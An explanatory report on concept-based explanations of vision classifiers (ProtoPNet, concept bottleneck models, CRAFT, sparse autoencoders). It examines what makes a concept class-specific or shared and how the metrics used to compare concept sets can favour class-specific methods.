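# Class-specific and shared concepts in vision models, and the bias of metrics that compare them

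## How vision models are explained through concepts

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as bird species. Concept-based explanation methods describe what happens between the pixels and the scores in terms of visual patterns that a person can recognise, such as a wing or a wheel. They also estimate how much each pattern contributed to the score for a class.

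Much of the interest in concepts comes from the limits of heat maps. These older explanations colour each pixel by its importance to the decision, which shows where the evidence lies but not what pattern the network detected there. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a standard network classified as "shovel". The heat map did not explain the mistake. The concept-based analysis pointed to two patterns behind it: dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

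### A sparrow, step by step

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, follow a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow through a network called ProtoPNet. The early layers turn the picture, 224 by 224 pixels, into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a feature vector, a list of a few hundred numbers that encodes what the network has computed about that region. During training the network has also learned a set of reference vectors of the same length, called prototypes, and one of them stands for the head of a clay-colored sparrow. For a new picture, the network measures the squared distance d² between this prototype and the vector in each of the 49 cells, and converts it into a similarity:

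similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the result finite. The value is large for a close match and falls towards zero as the distance grows. The best of the 49 cells scored 3.954. A second prototype, for the head of a Brewer's sparrow, reached only 1.447 on the same picture. If ε is ignored, these scores correspond to squared distances of roughly 0.02 and 0.31 (calculated here, not reported in the paper). The last layer multiplies each prototype's best similarity by a weight and adds the results, so the strong match pushes the prediction towards "clay-colored sparrow".

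A *concept* is a visual pattern that a model or an explanation method treats as one unit, in this case the head of a clay-colored sparrow. Its *activation* is its value for a given image, here 3.954. Its *attribution map* shows how much each pixel contributes to that activation. Chen and colleagues make this map by enlarging the 7-by-7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph, which highlights the best-matching region.

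This enlargement is only approximate, because the vector in a cell usually depends on far more of the picture than the square beneath it. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) instead builds a classifier in which the pixels' contributions add up exactly to a concept's activation, and the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the class score. In one example, a concept for the colour yellow supplies 4.3% of the score for "school bus".

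A *concept set* is all the concepts that a method uses to explain a model on a dataset. The network contains only numbers, so a person often adds labels such as "head" or "yellow" last, by looking at the images with the highest activations and naming what they have in common.

### Where the concepts come from

Prototype networks classify images by comparing them with stored examples. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) describes the common design: a network extracts a grid of features, each prototype produces a map of similarities over that grid, and the highest value in each map goes to the final classification layer. This doesn't require labelled parts, and ProtoPNet, for example, learns from species names alone. During training, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a real picture of the same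 species, so a user can view any prototype as a piece of a photograph. Each species has ten prototypes of its own, or 2,000 for 200 species. Some later designs let species share prototypes, or replace the stored vectors with channels of the network (a channel is one position in the feature vector, followed across the grid).

A concept bottleneck model uses a list of concepts chosen by people. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained a network g to predict 112 attributes of a bird, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a second stage f to predict the species from those 112 scores alone, so the prediction for an image x is f(g(x)). A user who sees that the model has the wing colour wrong can correct that score and get a new prediction. The best version was slightly less accurate on birds than an ordinary network, misclassifying 19.9% of the test images compared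 with 17.5%. However, a score may not respond to the concept it is named after. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) restricted a model to small image patches to see which region determined each score, and found that it used the bird's head as a proxy for body, wing and tail concepts.

The remaining family extracts concepts from the features of a network that someone has already trained. CRAFT does this by factorisation. It cuts crops out of the images that the network assigns to one class, records a feature vector for each crop, and stacks these vectors as the rows of a table A. It then searches for two smaller tables, U and W, which contain no negative numbers and whose product comes as close as possible to the original:

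A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a concept, represented as a direction in feature space, and U gives the amount of each concept in each crop. For the class "chain saw", Fel and colleagues obtained concepts that appear to show the engine and the blade, along with others for human heads, jeans and tree trunks. The network had learned the last three even though they belong to a chain saw's usual surroundings, not to the saw itself.

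A *sparse autoencoder* does a similar job with a small neural network of its own. An encoder turns a feature vector x into a longer list of activations u, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

u = ReLU(Ex + b),  x ≈ Du

E, b and D are learned, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training keeps the reconstruction error low while penalising or capping the number of active units, so each vector has to be reconstructed from only a few units. Researchers treat each unit as a concept. The autoencoders in FaCT have 8,192 or 16,384 units, of which at most 16 to 64, depending on the layer, are active at any position in the image. These autoencoders are part of the classifier, which computes its class scores from the reconstructed features. CRAFT, by contrast, leaves the classifier unchanged and has to estimate afterwards how much each concept mattered.

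It is unsettled whether these units match what a person would call a concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes several known failures. A single concept such as "striped belly" can split into one unit for the stripes and another for the belly, and patterns that often occur together can merge into one unit. Existing metrics do not settle the question either. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compares established interpretability metrics for sparse autoencoders in vision and reports that they do not correlate with one another, so a method can look good or bad depending on which metric its developers choose.

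### The test images

Researchers usually test prototype networks and concept bottleneck models on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes 11,788 pictures of 200 species, with about 60 pictures for most species. For each picture, five paid online workers marked the positions of 15 body parts or noted that a part was not visible, and the dataset records the median of their clicks. These position labels are called *part annotations*. Because the 15 parts are the same for all 200 species, a researcher can check whether a supposed wing concept falls on wings in any of them. The usual split, as given in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), has 5,994 pictures for training and 5,794 for testing, or about 29 test pictures per species.

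The dataset also has 312 yes-or-no attributes per picture, such as a particular belly colour, but these are less reliable. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If annotators marked black wings in more than half of the crow pictures, every crow picture gets that label. They also dropped attributes that were present in too few species, which left 112. The vote removes errors, but it also labels wings that are out of sight and erases differences between males and females. Saralajew and colleagues found that the species-level labels match the annotations of individual pictures only about 82% of the time.

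ImageNet is much larger and more varied. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a version with 1,000 classes, from everyday objects to 120 breeds of dog. It has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, with 50 validation images per class. Many images have boxes around whole objects, but the dataset has no part annotations. Other researchers have since added them for a limited number of classes. Caltech, which hosts the bird dataset, warns that some of that dataset's images also appear in ImageNet, so a network trained first on ImageNet may already have been trained on some of the bird images later used to test it.

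### Comparing image regions without part labels

Without part annotations, a researcher can still ask whether the regions that a concept highlights in different pictures resemble each other. One way is to pass the pictures through a separate vision network and compare the feature vectors at the highlighted places. The standard measure for two vectors a and b is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

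cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point opposite ways. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96, and for (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is 0. The same calculation applies to real feature vectors, which have hundreds of entries.

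The outcome depends on the network that supplies the vectors, and a common choice is DINOv2. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues trained it at Meta on 142 million unlabelled images (*DINOv2*, 2023). One network, the "student", learns to match the output of a second, the "teacher", which is a running average of earlier versions of the student. The two receive different crops of the same image, and the student must also match the teacher's output on patches that are hidden from the student. The trained model produces a feature vector for each small patch of an image. Patches that show the same part of an object tend to have similar vectors, even when the pose or drawing style differs, although the model was not trained to identify parts. In one example from the paper, the wing of a plane matches the wing of a bird. Meta has since released a successor, DINOv3 (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), but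 Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used the small version of DINOv2 in their score for comparing concept sets.

### One wing concept or two hundred

Suppose two methods explain the same bird classifier. Method A has 200 wing concepts, one for each species. Method B has a single wing concept for all birds. Suppose also that both work perfectly, so that in every test picture the attribution map covers only the wing.

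A concept's *consistency* is the degree to which it picks out the same kind of thing in different images. One natural measure is the average cosine similarity between the highlighted regions, taken over every pair of images in which the concept is active. Method A's concept for the clay-colored sparrow is active in about 29 test images, and every pair shows two birds of the same species. Method B's concept is active in all 5,794 test images, and by simple counting, only about one in 200 of its pairs shows two birds of the same species. The rest show different species, such as a sparrow and a pelican.

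The wings of two clay-colored sparrows look more alike than those of a sparrow and a pelican. Method A, which gives each class its own concepts, will therefore tend to score higher than method B, which shares concepts across classes, even though neither has made a mistake. The difference comes from the *evaluation pool*, the set of images on which each concept is scored, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues identify it as a bias towards class-specific methods. It also makes a low score hard to interpret. Method B's concept may score badly because it responds to wings in some images and tails or branches in others, or because it always responds to wings but its pool includes pelicans.

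## What it means for a concept to be class-specific or shared

Method A in the wing example was class-specific because it gave each species its own wing concept. Its concept for the clay-colored sparrow might still respond to the wing of a Brewer's sparrow, and the scores of other species might still depend on that concept. Papers use "class-specific" to mean that a concept is assigned to one class, that it responds only to images of that class, or that it affects only that class's score, often without distinguishing these meanings.

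A concept is class-specific *by assignment* if the method assigns it to one class, as ProtoPNet does with its prototypes. It is class-specific *by activation* if it activates only on images of one class, and *by use* if only one class's score depends on it. A shared concept is assigned to several classes, activates on images of several classes, or contributes to several classes' scores. The method's design determines assignment, but activation has to be measured on a set of images, and use depends on how the rest of the network processes the concept.

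### Each sense without the others

ProtoPNet's prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow is assigned to that species, but it also responded weakly to the clay-colored sparrow. ProtoPNet's similarity formula never gives exactly zero, so none of its prototypes is strictly class-specific if that means activating for only one class.

Sparse autoencoders, such as the one in FaCT, don't assign units to classes, but Parchami-Araghi and colleagues still found units in FaCT that they describe as class-specific. These include units for a ping-pong ball, the beak of a junco and the fur of a Saint Bernard.

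To test whether concepts were specific by use, they examined a picture of basketball that the model had labelled "volleyball". Concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs added to both the volleyball and basketball scores. Two other concepts, which an automatic labelling tool named "volleyball" and "basketball", each contributed to only one score. Both were active on the picture, so the volleyball concept was specific by use but not by activation. However, the comparison covered only the twelve largest contributors to each score, so it may have missed small contributions from these two concepts to the other score.

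A concept can also fire mainly on one class but affect accuracy on another. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes experiments in which Zhou and colleagues switched off units that responded mostly to one class. Accuracy fell for particular classes, but not always for the class the unit had responded to most.

### Concept-label entropy

Specificity by activation comes in degrees, because a concept may fire strongly on one class and faintly on a dozen others. *Concept-label entropy* measures the spread. It starts from the share of a concept's activation that falls on each class l:

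p(l) = (sum of activations on images of class l) / (sum of activations on all images)

It then condenses the shares into one number:

H = −Σ p(l) log p(l)

The sum runs over all classes, the logarithm is natural, and a class with no share adds nothing. If all the activation falls on one class, that class has p = 1, so H = −log 1 = 0. For two classes with half each, H = −2 × 0.5 × log 0.5 = 0.69. An even spread over ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives the maximum, log 1000 = 6.9. Raising e to the power H converts the entropy into a number of classes (1, 2 and 1,000 in these cases), so an entropy of 4.6 corresponds to an even spread over about 100 classes.

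Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, used this entropy to sort the 49,152 units of an autoencoder trained on features from CLIP, a network that learns from images paired with text. Among the units they could interpret, those with low entropy responded to distinctive content, such as a single class, and those with high entropy responded to a style the images shared. But many units with high entropy fired rarely and weakly and had no recognisable meaning. High entropy means that a unit's activation is spread over many classes, which noise would also produce.

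The entropy also depends on which images are included. Lim and colleagues computed it only on each unit's reference images, the ones that activate it most. Suppose a concept activates on all 50 validation images of one ImageNet class, and slightly less strongly on a single image from each of the other 999 classes. Its top 50 images all belong to one class, so the entropy over them is 0. Over all 50,000 images, the entropy is about 6.8, close to the maximum, because the 999 weaker activations add up to more than the 50 stronger ones (calculated here).

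Parchami-Araghi and colleagues applied the measure to FaCT on ImageNet, using a convolutional network (DenseNet) and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. In both networks, entropy varied widely between concepts, even in late layers. An earlier block of the DenseNet had a larger proportion of high-entropy concepts. A "fox head" concept was exclusive to two classes, so its entropy cannot exceed 0.69. "Animal eyes" had higher entropy because many species shared it, and "fur" and "white shirt" were also widely shared. These results are good evidence that not every concept in a late layer belongs to one class. However, this analysis counts each concept once, regardless of how much it contributes to predictions.

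### Selectivity in single units

An older line of research asked a similar question about individual channels of a network, without extracting concepts first. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a *class selectivity index* from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. The index is 0 if every class has the same average and 1 if the unit fires for one class only. The index rose with depth in networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The later FaCT results for DenseNet suggest the same trend.

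Morcos and colleagues then tested whether selective units matter more. They set one unit at a time to zero, a procedure called ablation, and recorded how much the network's error grew. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in error from removing it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of this correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.095.

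Leavitt and Morcos stress that ablating a single unit can miss important information when several units carry it, because removing one of them does little harm. They point to a study by Amjad and colleagues, which confirmed the results for single units but found signs that selectivity helps when many units are removed together. Ablation also cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units.

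Leavitt and Morcos therefore intervened during training. They added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises the average selectivity index of all layers except the output layer, which has to be selective. With a moderate penalty, the accuracy of the network ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, rose from 51.57% to 53.60%, while its mean selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. On CIFAR-10, they could cut selectivity about twentyfold while accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength they tried, and at the strongest settings ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. They also checked whether the penalised networks had moved the selectivity from single units into combinations of units, and found that it had declined there too.

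*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from this work that the class selectivity of single neurons may be misleading. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity is important for learning during the first passes through the training data. Both findings may hold, because a moderate penalty on selectivity still leaves some of it in place while the network is learning. All of these experiments concern single units, mostly in fairly small convolutional networks, and the results may not carry over to the units of a sparse autoencoder. They do undermine the inference that a unit is important for a class because it fires only on that class.

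### Dependence and class-independence

Q-SENN and QPM are image classifiers designed to avoid "class detectors", features that recognise a whole class and so explain it only in terms of itself. Both describe each of the 200 bird species in CUB with about five features from a common pool of 50, so each feature is used for about 20 species on average.

Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Q-SENN*, measured the *dependence* γ of a prediction on its most important feature. For each image, the effect of feature j is the size of its contribution to the predicted class c:

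e_j = |w_cj f_j|

γ = average over images of (max_j e_j / Σ_j e_j)

Here f_j is the feature's activation and w_cj is its weight for class c. On CUB, γ was 30.0% for Q-SENN and 46.9% for its predecessor, the SLDD-Model. It was 10.4% for an ordinary network, but that network uses 2,048 features for each decision, so comparing γ is fair only between models that use similarly few features. With five features per class, γ cannot fall below 20%.

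Dependence measures how much of one class's score comes from a single feature. It doesn't measure whether other classes also use that feature, so it isn't a direct test of specificity by use. A model with five equally strong detectors for the same species would reach the ideal value of 20% even if no other class used any of them.

Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, introduced a measure that catches this case. *Class-independence* τ looks at where each feature's activation falls:

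τ = 1 − (1/n) Σ_d max_c [ Σ_(images of c) (f_d − min f_d) / Σ_(all images) (f_d − min f_d) ]

The sum over d covers the model's n features. Subtracting a feature's minimum sets its lowest activation to zero. The fraction in brackets is then the share p(l) from the entropy formula, and τ uses only the largest share for each feature. On CUB, QPM scored 97.0% and PIP-Net, a prototype network, scored 75.6%. This means that, on average, a PIP-Net feature has 24.4% of its activation on one species, compared with 3.0% for QPM and 0.5% for a perfectly even spread. An ordinary network, whose features are not meant to be interpretable, had the highest score in the comparison, 98.0%. So high class-independence, like high entropy, does not guarantee a meaningful shared concept.

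If each QPM feature activated only on its assigned species, its top species would receive at least 5% of the activation on average, because there are 20 species per feature. The QPM score is 3.0%, so some of the activation falls on species to which the feature is not assigned (calculated here from the published figures).

The next table shows the three activation measures for four invented concepts. The values were calculated for this report, assuming 1,000 classes with 50 images each and equal activation wherever a concept fires. The last column gives τ for a single feature.

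| Where the concept fires | Entropy H | Selectivity index | Class-independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image of one class | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Every image of two classes | 0.69 | 0.998 | 0.5 |
| Every image of one class, one image of each other class | 6.77 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Half the images of every class | 6.91 | 0 | 0.999 |

The measures disagree most in the third row. Images of the main class always activate the concept and images of other classes rarely do, so the selectivity index is close to 1. But there are so many other classes that only about 5% of the activations come from the main class, so entropy and class-independence are close to their maximum. Calling this concept "class-specific" or "shared" is therefore ambiguous unless the paper names the measure.

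### A fox head, a beach and two floors

A part found in two species is shared under a strict definition, yet its selectivity index in the table is 0.998. Whether a concept counts as class-specific also depends on how finely the dataset divides its classes. If ImageNet merged the two classes in which FaCT's fox-head concept fires, the concept would become class-specific without any change to the network. A concept for dog faces could reach an entropy of log 120, or 4.8, across ImageNet's 120 breeds, but its entropy would be 0 in a dataset with a single class for dogs. ImageNet's labels follow a hierarchy of meanings, so Lim and colleagues also computed the standard deviation of the labels among a unit's reference images to distinguish related classes from unrelated ones.

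A model can use shared features and still tell similar classes apart. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), a successor to QPM, shows a model that represents the shiny cowbird and the bronzed cowbird by three features each. Two are the same for both birds, and the model distinguishes the species by the bronzed cowbird's red eye. In a small worked example, ordinary training gave the feature that differs a correction signal roughly 4,000 times as strong as the signal for the shared ones, which pushes it to respond to other traits of its class as well. The feature's assignment stays the same, but it gradually comes to act more like a detector for the whole class.

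A background concept can have high entropy across classes and still be closely associated with one of them. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) reports that about 75% of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback sea turtles show a beach. Entropy depends instead on the share of beach activations that come from turtle pictures. If nine other classes had beaches just as often, and no others had any, a beach concept would have an entropy of log 10, or about 2.3, even though about 75% of turtle pictures would still show a beach.

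Choi and Lim separate such associations from the evidence needed to recognise a class. For each concept, they hide the image region where it fires and measure how far confidence in the class drops (necessity), then keep only that region and measure how much confidence remains (sufficiency). Concepts with a high average of the two scores are "target" concepts, such as a turtle's shell. The rest are "context", and a context concept that is unusually strong in a class, like the beach, counts as a "bias". The confidence comes from CLIP, so the test shows what CLIP needs to recognise a turtle, but a classifier trained on the same pictures may well rely on the beach.

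TravelingBirds, a version of CUB with altered backgrounds, shows how much a classifier can rely on the background. Its training images link each species to a type of background, and its test images break that link. Norrenbrock and colleagues found that an ordinary network scored 86.7% on the original birds and 39.4% on TravelingBirds, while Q-SENN scored 85.9% and 67.3%. A concept for one of these backgrounds would have low entropy on the training images and higher entropy on the test images, even though the trained network uses it the same way on both.

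Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also explained the basketball picture with CRAFT, using a different network. CRAFT produced separate lists of concepts for basketball and volleyball, and each list contained what looks like the same concept, a floor. The two floor concepts are class-specific by assignment. If each is scored only on pictures of its own sport, its entropy is 0 whatever it detects. Running both on pictures of both sports would show whether they respond to the same floor.

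## Why methods learn concepts tied to one class

CRAFT analysed the basketball and volleyball pictures separately, so it could not have found a single floor concept shared by both classes. Its two class-specific floor concepts are therefore not evidence that the network detects two kinds of floor. In other methods, concepts become class-specific because of the training losses, the way researchers ask a language model for concepts, or the classification task itself. Only some of these causes reflect the network being explained.

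### Extraction one class at a time

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced ACE, an early method for finding concepts without human labels, which explains one class of a trained classifier at a time. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, they took 50 training images and segmented each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture whole objects as well as parts and textures. This gives up to 7,250 segments per class (calculated here). They passed every segment through the network and recorded its features in a late layer. A clustering algorithm grouped segments with similar features into 25 clusters, and they kept the 40 segments closest to the centre of each. Each cluster that passed a final filter became a concept.

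The filter removes groups whose segments come from only one or a few of the 50 images. Grass that appears in a single picture of a police van doesn't become a concept, even if grass is common in the rest of the dataset. Processing each class separately therefore affects which concepts are found, as well as keeping the concepts of different classes separate.

ACE tests each remaining concept by moving the features of the class's images slightly towards it, then ranks the concepts by the share of images whose class score rises. For basketball, the players' jerseys ranked first, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training pictures and found a jersey in 48 of them. In FaCT's explanation of the misclassified basketball picture, jerseys counted towards both basketball and volleyball. ACE could not have found this, because it never compares groups from different classes. It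 can also produce near-duplicates within one class, such as separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network represents these surfaces differently or the clustering split one concept into three.

CRAFT replaces the clustering with the factorisation A ≈ U Wᵀ described earlier, which allows a crop to contain several concepts in different amounts. Because A covers only one class, W contains only directions that help to rebuild that class's crops. To estimate how much concept i matters, CRAFT multiplies the concept amounts by random factors M between 0 and 1, rebuilds the features and records the resulting class score Y. The importance of the concept is its *total Sobol index*:

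S_i = E[ Var(Y | all factors except M_i) ] / Var(Y)

A concept's importance is the share of the variation in the score that remains, on average, when every factor except the concept's own stays fixed. The floor concepts for basketball and volleyball each receive an importance, and no later step checks whether they are the same direction.

CRAFT's algebra does not require separating images by class. Fel and colleagues allow the input to be any set of images one wishes to explain, including the whole dataset, but they chose single classes for their examples. They selected images by predicted class instead of true label so that the set would include the network's mistakes. After computing W, CRAFT can also compute the amounts u of its concepts in any other picture x by minimising ‖g(x) − u Wᵀ‖² over non-negative u, where g(x) is the picture's feature vector. A researcher could therefore measure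 how much of the basketball floor concept appears in volleyball pictures.

Another option is to undo the split afterwards. *Automatic Concept Embedding Model (ACEM)* (2023) describes a method that runs ACE on each class and then clusters the centres of all the concepts it finds, so that similar concepts from different classes can merge. Merging cannot recover concepts that ACE's filter removed for being rare within each class.

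For ACE and CRAFT, class-specificity by assignment comes from the method and would appear whatever the network had learned. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues call it a restrictive assumption that gives only a limited view of how a model shares concepts. Their autoencoder, trained on all classes together, found a wheel concept that several classes use. This shows that extraction across classes can find a shared concept where one exists, but it doesn't prove that the network Fel and colleagues analysed has a general wheel detector, because FaCT is a different network.

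### Losses that push classes apart

In ProtoPNet, the training process makes the network itself class-specific. Chen and colleagues fix the number of prototypes per class in advance, so each of the ten prototypes for a species belongs to that species before it has learned anything. They then train the prototypes and the feature-extracting layers together to minimise a sum of three terms:

loss = classification error + λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep

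Clst = (1/n) Σ_i min_(j in class y_i) min_z ‖z − p_j‖²

Sep = −(1/n) Σ_i min_(j not in class y_i) min_z ‖z − p_j‖²

The sums run over the n training images, y_i is the class of image i, z is any feature vector in that image's grid, and p_j is a prototype. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms. The *cluster cost*, Clst, is low if every image has a region close to a prototype of its own class. The *separation cost*, Sep, has a minus sign, so it is low if every region of each image is far from all prototypes of other classes. For example, if the squared distance from an image to the nearest such prototype rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the image's contribution changes from −0.1 to −0.5, and the loss falls.

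This creates a conflict that is clearest when species look alike. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, give the example of a Chipping Sparrow prototype that tends to match that bird's wing but must not match the almost identical wing of the Field Sparrow. If the network gave both wings the same feature vector, the cluster cost would pull the prototype towards that vector and the separation cost would push it away. Training can resolve this by changing the features until the two wings have different vectors, or by moving the prototype to another detail. Either way, the prototype stops representing the wing in general.

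The last layer adds to the pressure. Each prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class, and these weights stay fixed during the first stage of training. If the Chipping Sparrow's wing prototype has a similarity of 4 to a picture of a Field Sparrow, it adds 4 to the score for the wrong species and subtracts 2 from the score for the right one. The effect on training follows from the usual classification error, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Its slope with respect to the prototype's similarity s is

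d(error)/ds = 1.5 p

where p is the probability that the network gives to "Chipping Sparrow" (derived here). If the weights for other classes were 0 instead of −0.5, the slope would be p. The negative weights therefore make the push half as strong again, but some push would remain without them, because the prototype would still support the wrong species.

Huang and colleagues tested what happens without these connections between classes. Their *score aggregation module* replaces the last layer and computes the score of class k from that class's own prototypes only:

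score_k = Σ_(j in class k) w_j g_j

Here g_j is the prototype's highest similarity in the image, and the weights w_j are positive and sum to 1 within each class. For each prototype, they counted the prototypes of other species whose cosine similarity to it was above 0.6. The table gives the average count on CUB for four networks.

| Network | Without score aggregation | With score aggregation |
|---|---|---|
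| ResNet34 | 3.9 | 8.5 |
| ResNet152 | 4.7 | 9.8 |
| VGG19 | 7.3 | 10.8 |
| DenseNet121 | 6.2 | 11.8 |

The count rose in every network and roughly doubled in three of them, which is good evidence that the connections between classes had prevented species from learning similar prototypes. With ten prototypes per species, each prototype could resemble any of 1,990 in other species, so the counts are still low. One reason may be that Huang and colleagues' full model keeps the cluster and separation costs. The comparison also uses the network's own feature space, so it cannot show whether two similar prototypes represent the same body part.

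The module makes each prototype strictly class-specific by use, because the prototype now contributes to only one class's score. But it also makes prototypes of different species more alike, so they probably respond to more of the same images, which would make them less class-specific in another of the senses described earlier.

Two later steps in ProtoPNet reinforce the class split. One replaces each prototype with a feature vector from a picture of its own species, so the user never sees a prototype illustrated by another species. The other prunes prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes. Chen and colleagues report that these prototypes usually show background, but the rule could also remove one that responds to the wings of several species.

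The prototypes in a trained ProtoPNet are thus really class-specific, but because its designers made them so. Schlinge and colleagues write that the initial weights ensure this. They contrast ProtoPNet with PIP-Net, which first trains its prototypes without class labels to obtain general features. A network can therefore classify by prototypes without giving each class its own prototypes.

### Concept lists requested class by class

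Hand-labelled concepts are expensive, so many recent concept bottleneck models get their concepts from a language model. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, introduced one of these, LaBo. They prompted the language model GPT-3 with requests such as "describe what the axolotl looks like" and collected 500 sentences for each class. A second language model split the sentences into short phrases, and a text search deleted the class names. LaBo then selects the same number of phrases for every class, partly by a discriminability score:

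D(c) = Σ_y s(y) log s(y)

LaBo uses CLIP to measure how well phrase c matches the training images of each class on average, and s(y) is class y's share of the total across classes. The formula is the negative of the concept-label entropy from the previous section, so LaBo favours low-entropy phrases, which match a few classes much better than the rest. A second term in the selection favours variety within each class's list.

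Yang and colleagues also tie phrases to classes in the classifier, where each phrase starts with a higher weight for the class whose list it came from. The weights of a phrase add up to 1 across the classes, so a phrase that supports many classes can support each of them only weakly. However, CLIP scores every phrase on every picture, and "brown head with white stripes" may score highly for any bird that fits the description. LaBo therefore assigns each concept to one class, but the concept can still activate on pictures of other classes, and training can change its weights.

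*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) also uses the class lists to set the training labels. A language model first lists visual features for each class. An object detector then searches each training image for the features listed for that image's own class. The image gets the label 1 for each concept detected with enough confidence, and 0 for every other concept in the dataset.

Suppose that "black wings" is on the list for crows but not on the list for ravens. The detector is never used to check pictures of ravens for black wings, so under the labelling rule every raven in the training set is labelled as not having them. A network that perfectly learns these labels detects "black wings on a crow", although the concept is still called "black wings". The detector was meant to make concepts more accurate, and it does exclude ones that no picture can show, such as "loud music", which an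 earlier method used.

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) attribute information leakage in VLG-CBM to this labelling by class. They take their own concepts from a sparse autoencoder and ask a multimodal language model to mark each concept as present or absent in about 1,000 pictures. The autoencoder's unit for the concept is active in about half of these pictures, and the researchers spread both halves across the classes to avoid tying the concept to any one class. A raven can then be a positive example of black wings.

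Separate lists for each class also contain duplicate concepts. *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a tail", which is listed once for each of several classes that have one. The language model wrote the lists without access to an image classifier, so the duplicates are not evidence about one. In LaBo they remain mostly repeated entries in the lists, but in VLG-CBM, training on the labels can turn them into separate detectors inside the network.

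### The pull of the class labels

The classification task can also tie features to classes, regardless of the explanation method. A classifier's last layer must separate the classes with a linear rule, which is easiest if all images of one class have similar features. *Neural collapse* is the tendency of these features to merge in layers closer to the output. Fel and colleagues present it as a common assumption about classifiers and argue that it blends different concepts in late layers.

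Complete collapse would give every picture of a class the same feature vector. Any concept computed from that vector would have the same value throughout the class, so a wheel concept would be just as active for a bus whose wheels are hidden. Buses and cars could still share that concept. But training would strongly push a sparse autoencoder to learn one unit per class, because it could then rebuild every vector exactly with a single active unit. This is a thought experiment made for this report, and real networks don't collapse completely. FaCT's late layers, for example, still contained many high-entropy concepts. But the thought experiment explains how an autoencoder that never receives a class label could end up with class-specific units.

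CRAFT addresses the blending by returning to an earlier layer. For a concept that is hard to interpret, it takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorises their features from that layer into sub-concepts. To test the result, Fel and colleagues showed people five crops from one class and asked them to find the one that belonged to a different concept. Among 37 laypeople, accuracy rose from 61.1% for the original concepts to 67.0% for the sub-concepts. Among 36 machine-learning experts, it rose from 70.2% to 74.8%, which was not statistically significant. These results only modestly support the idea that late layers merge concepts. Sub-concepts are also narrower, which could make the odd crop easier to spot in any layer.

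Concept bottleneck models experience the same pull at the level of named concepts. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define one form of *leakage* as the case where the learned concept scores contain more information about the class than the true concepts do. They demonstrate it with two yes-no concepts and a class label that is positive if at least one of the concepts is present. They trained the two stages of the model together to minimise

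λ × concept error + class error

With λ = 0.01, so that errors in the concepts were penalized only lightly, the scores for concept 1 followed the class label more closely than they followed concept 1. If the four combinations of the two concepts are equally common, the true concept 1 carries 0.31 bits of information about the class, while a score that reproduces the class label carries 0.81 bits (calculated here). The 0.5-bit difference would be leakage.

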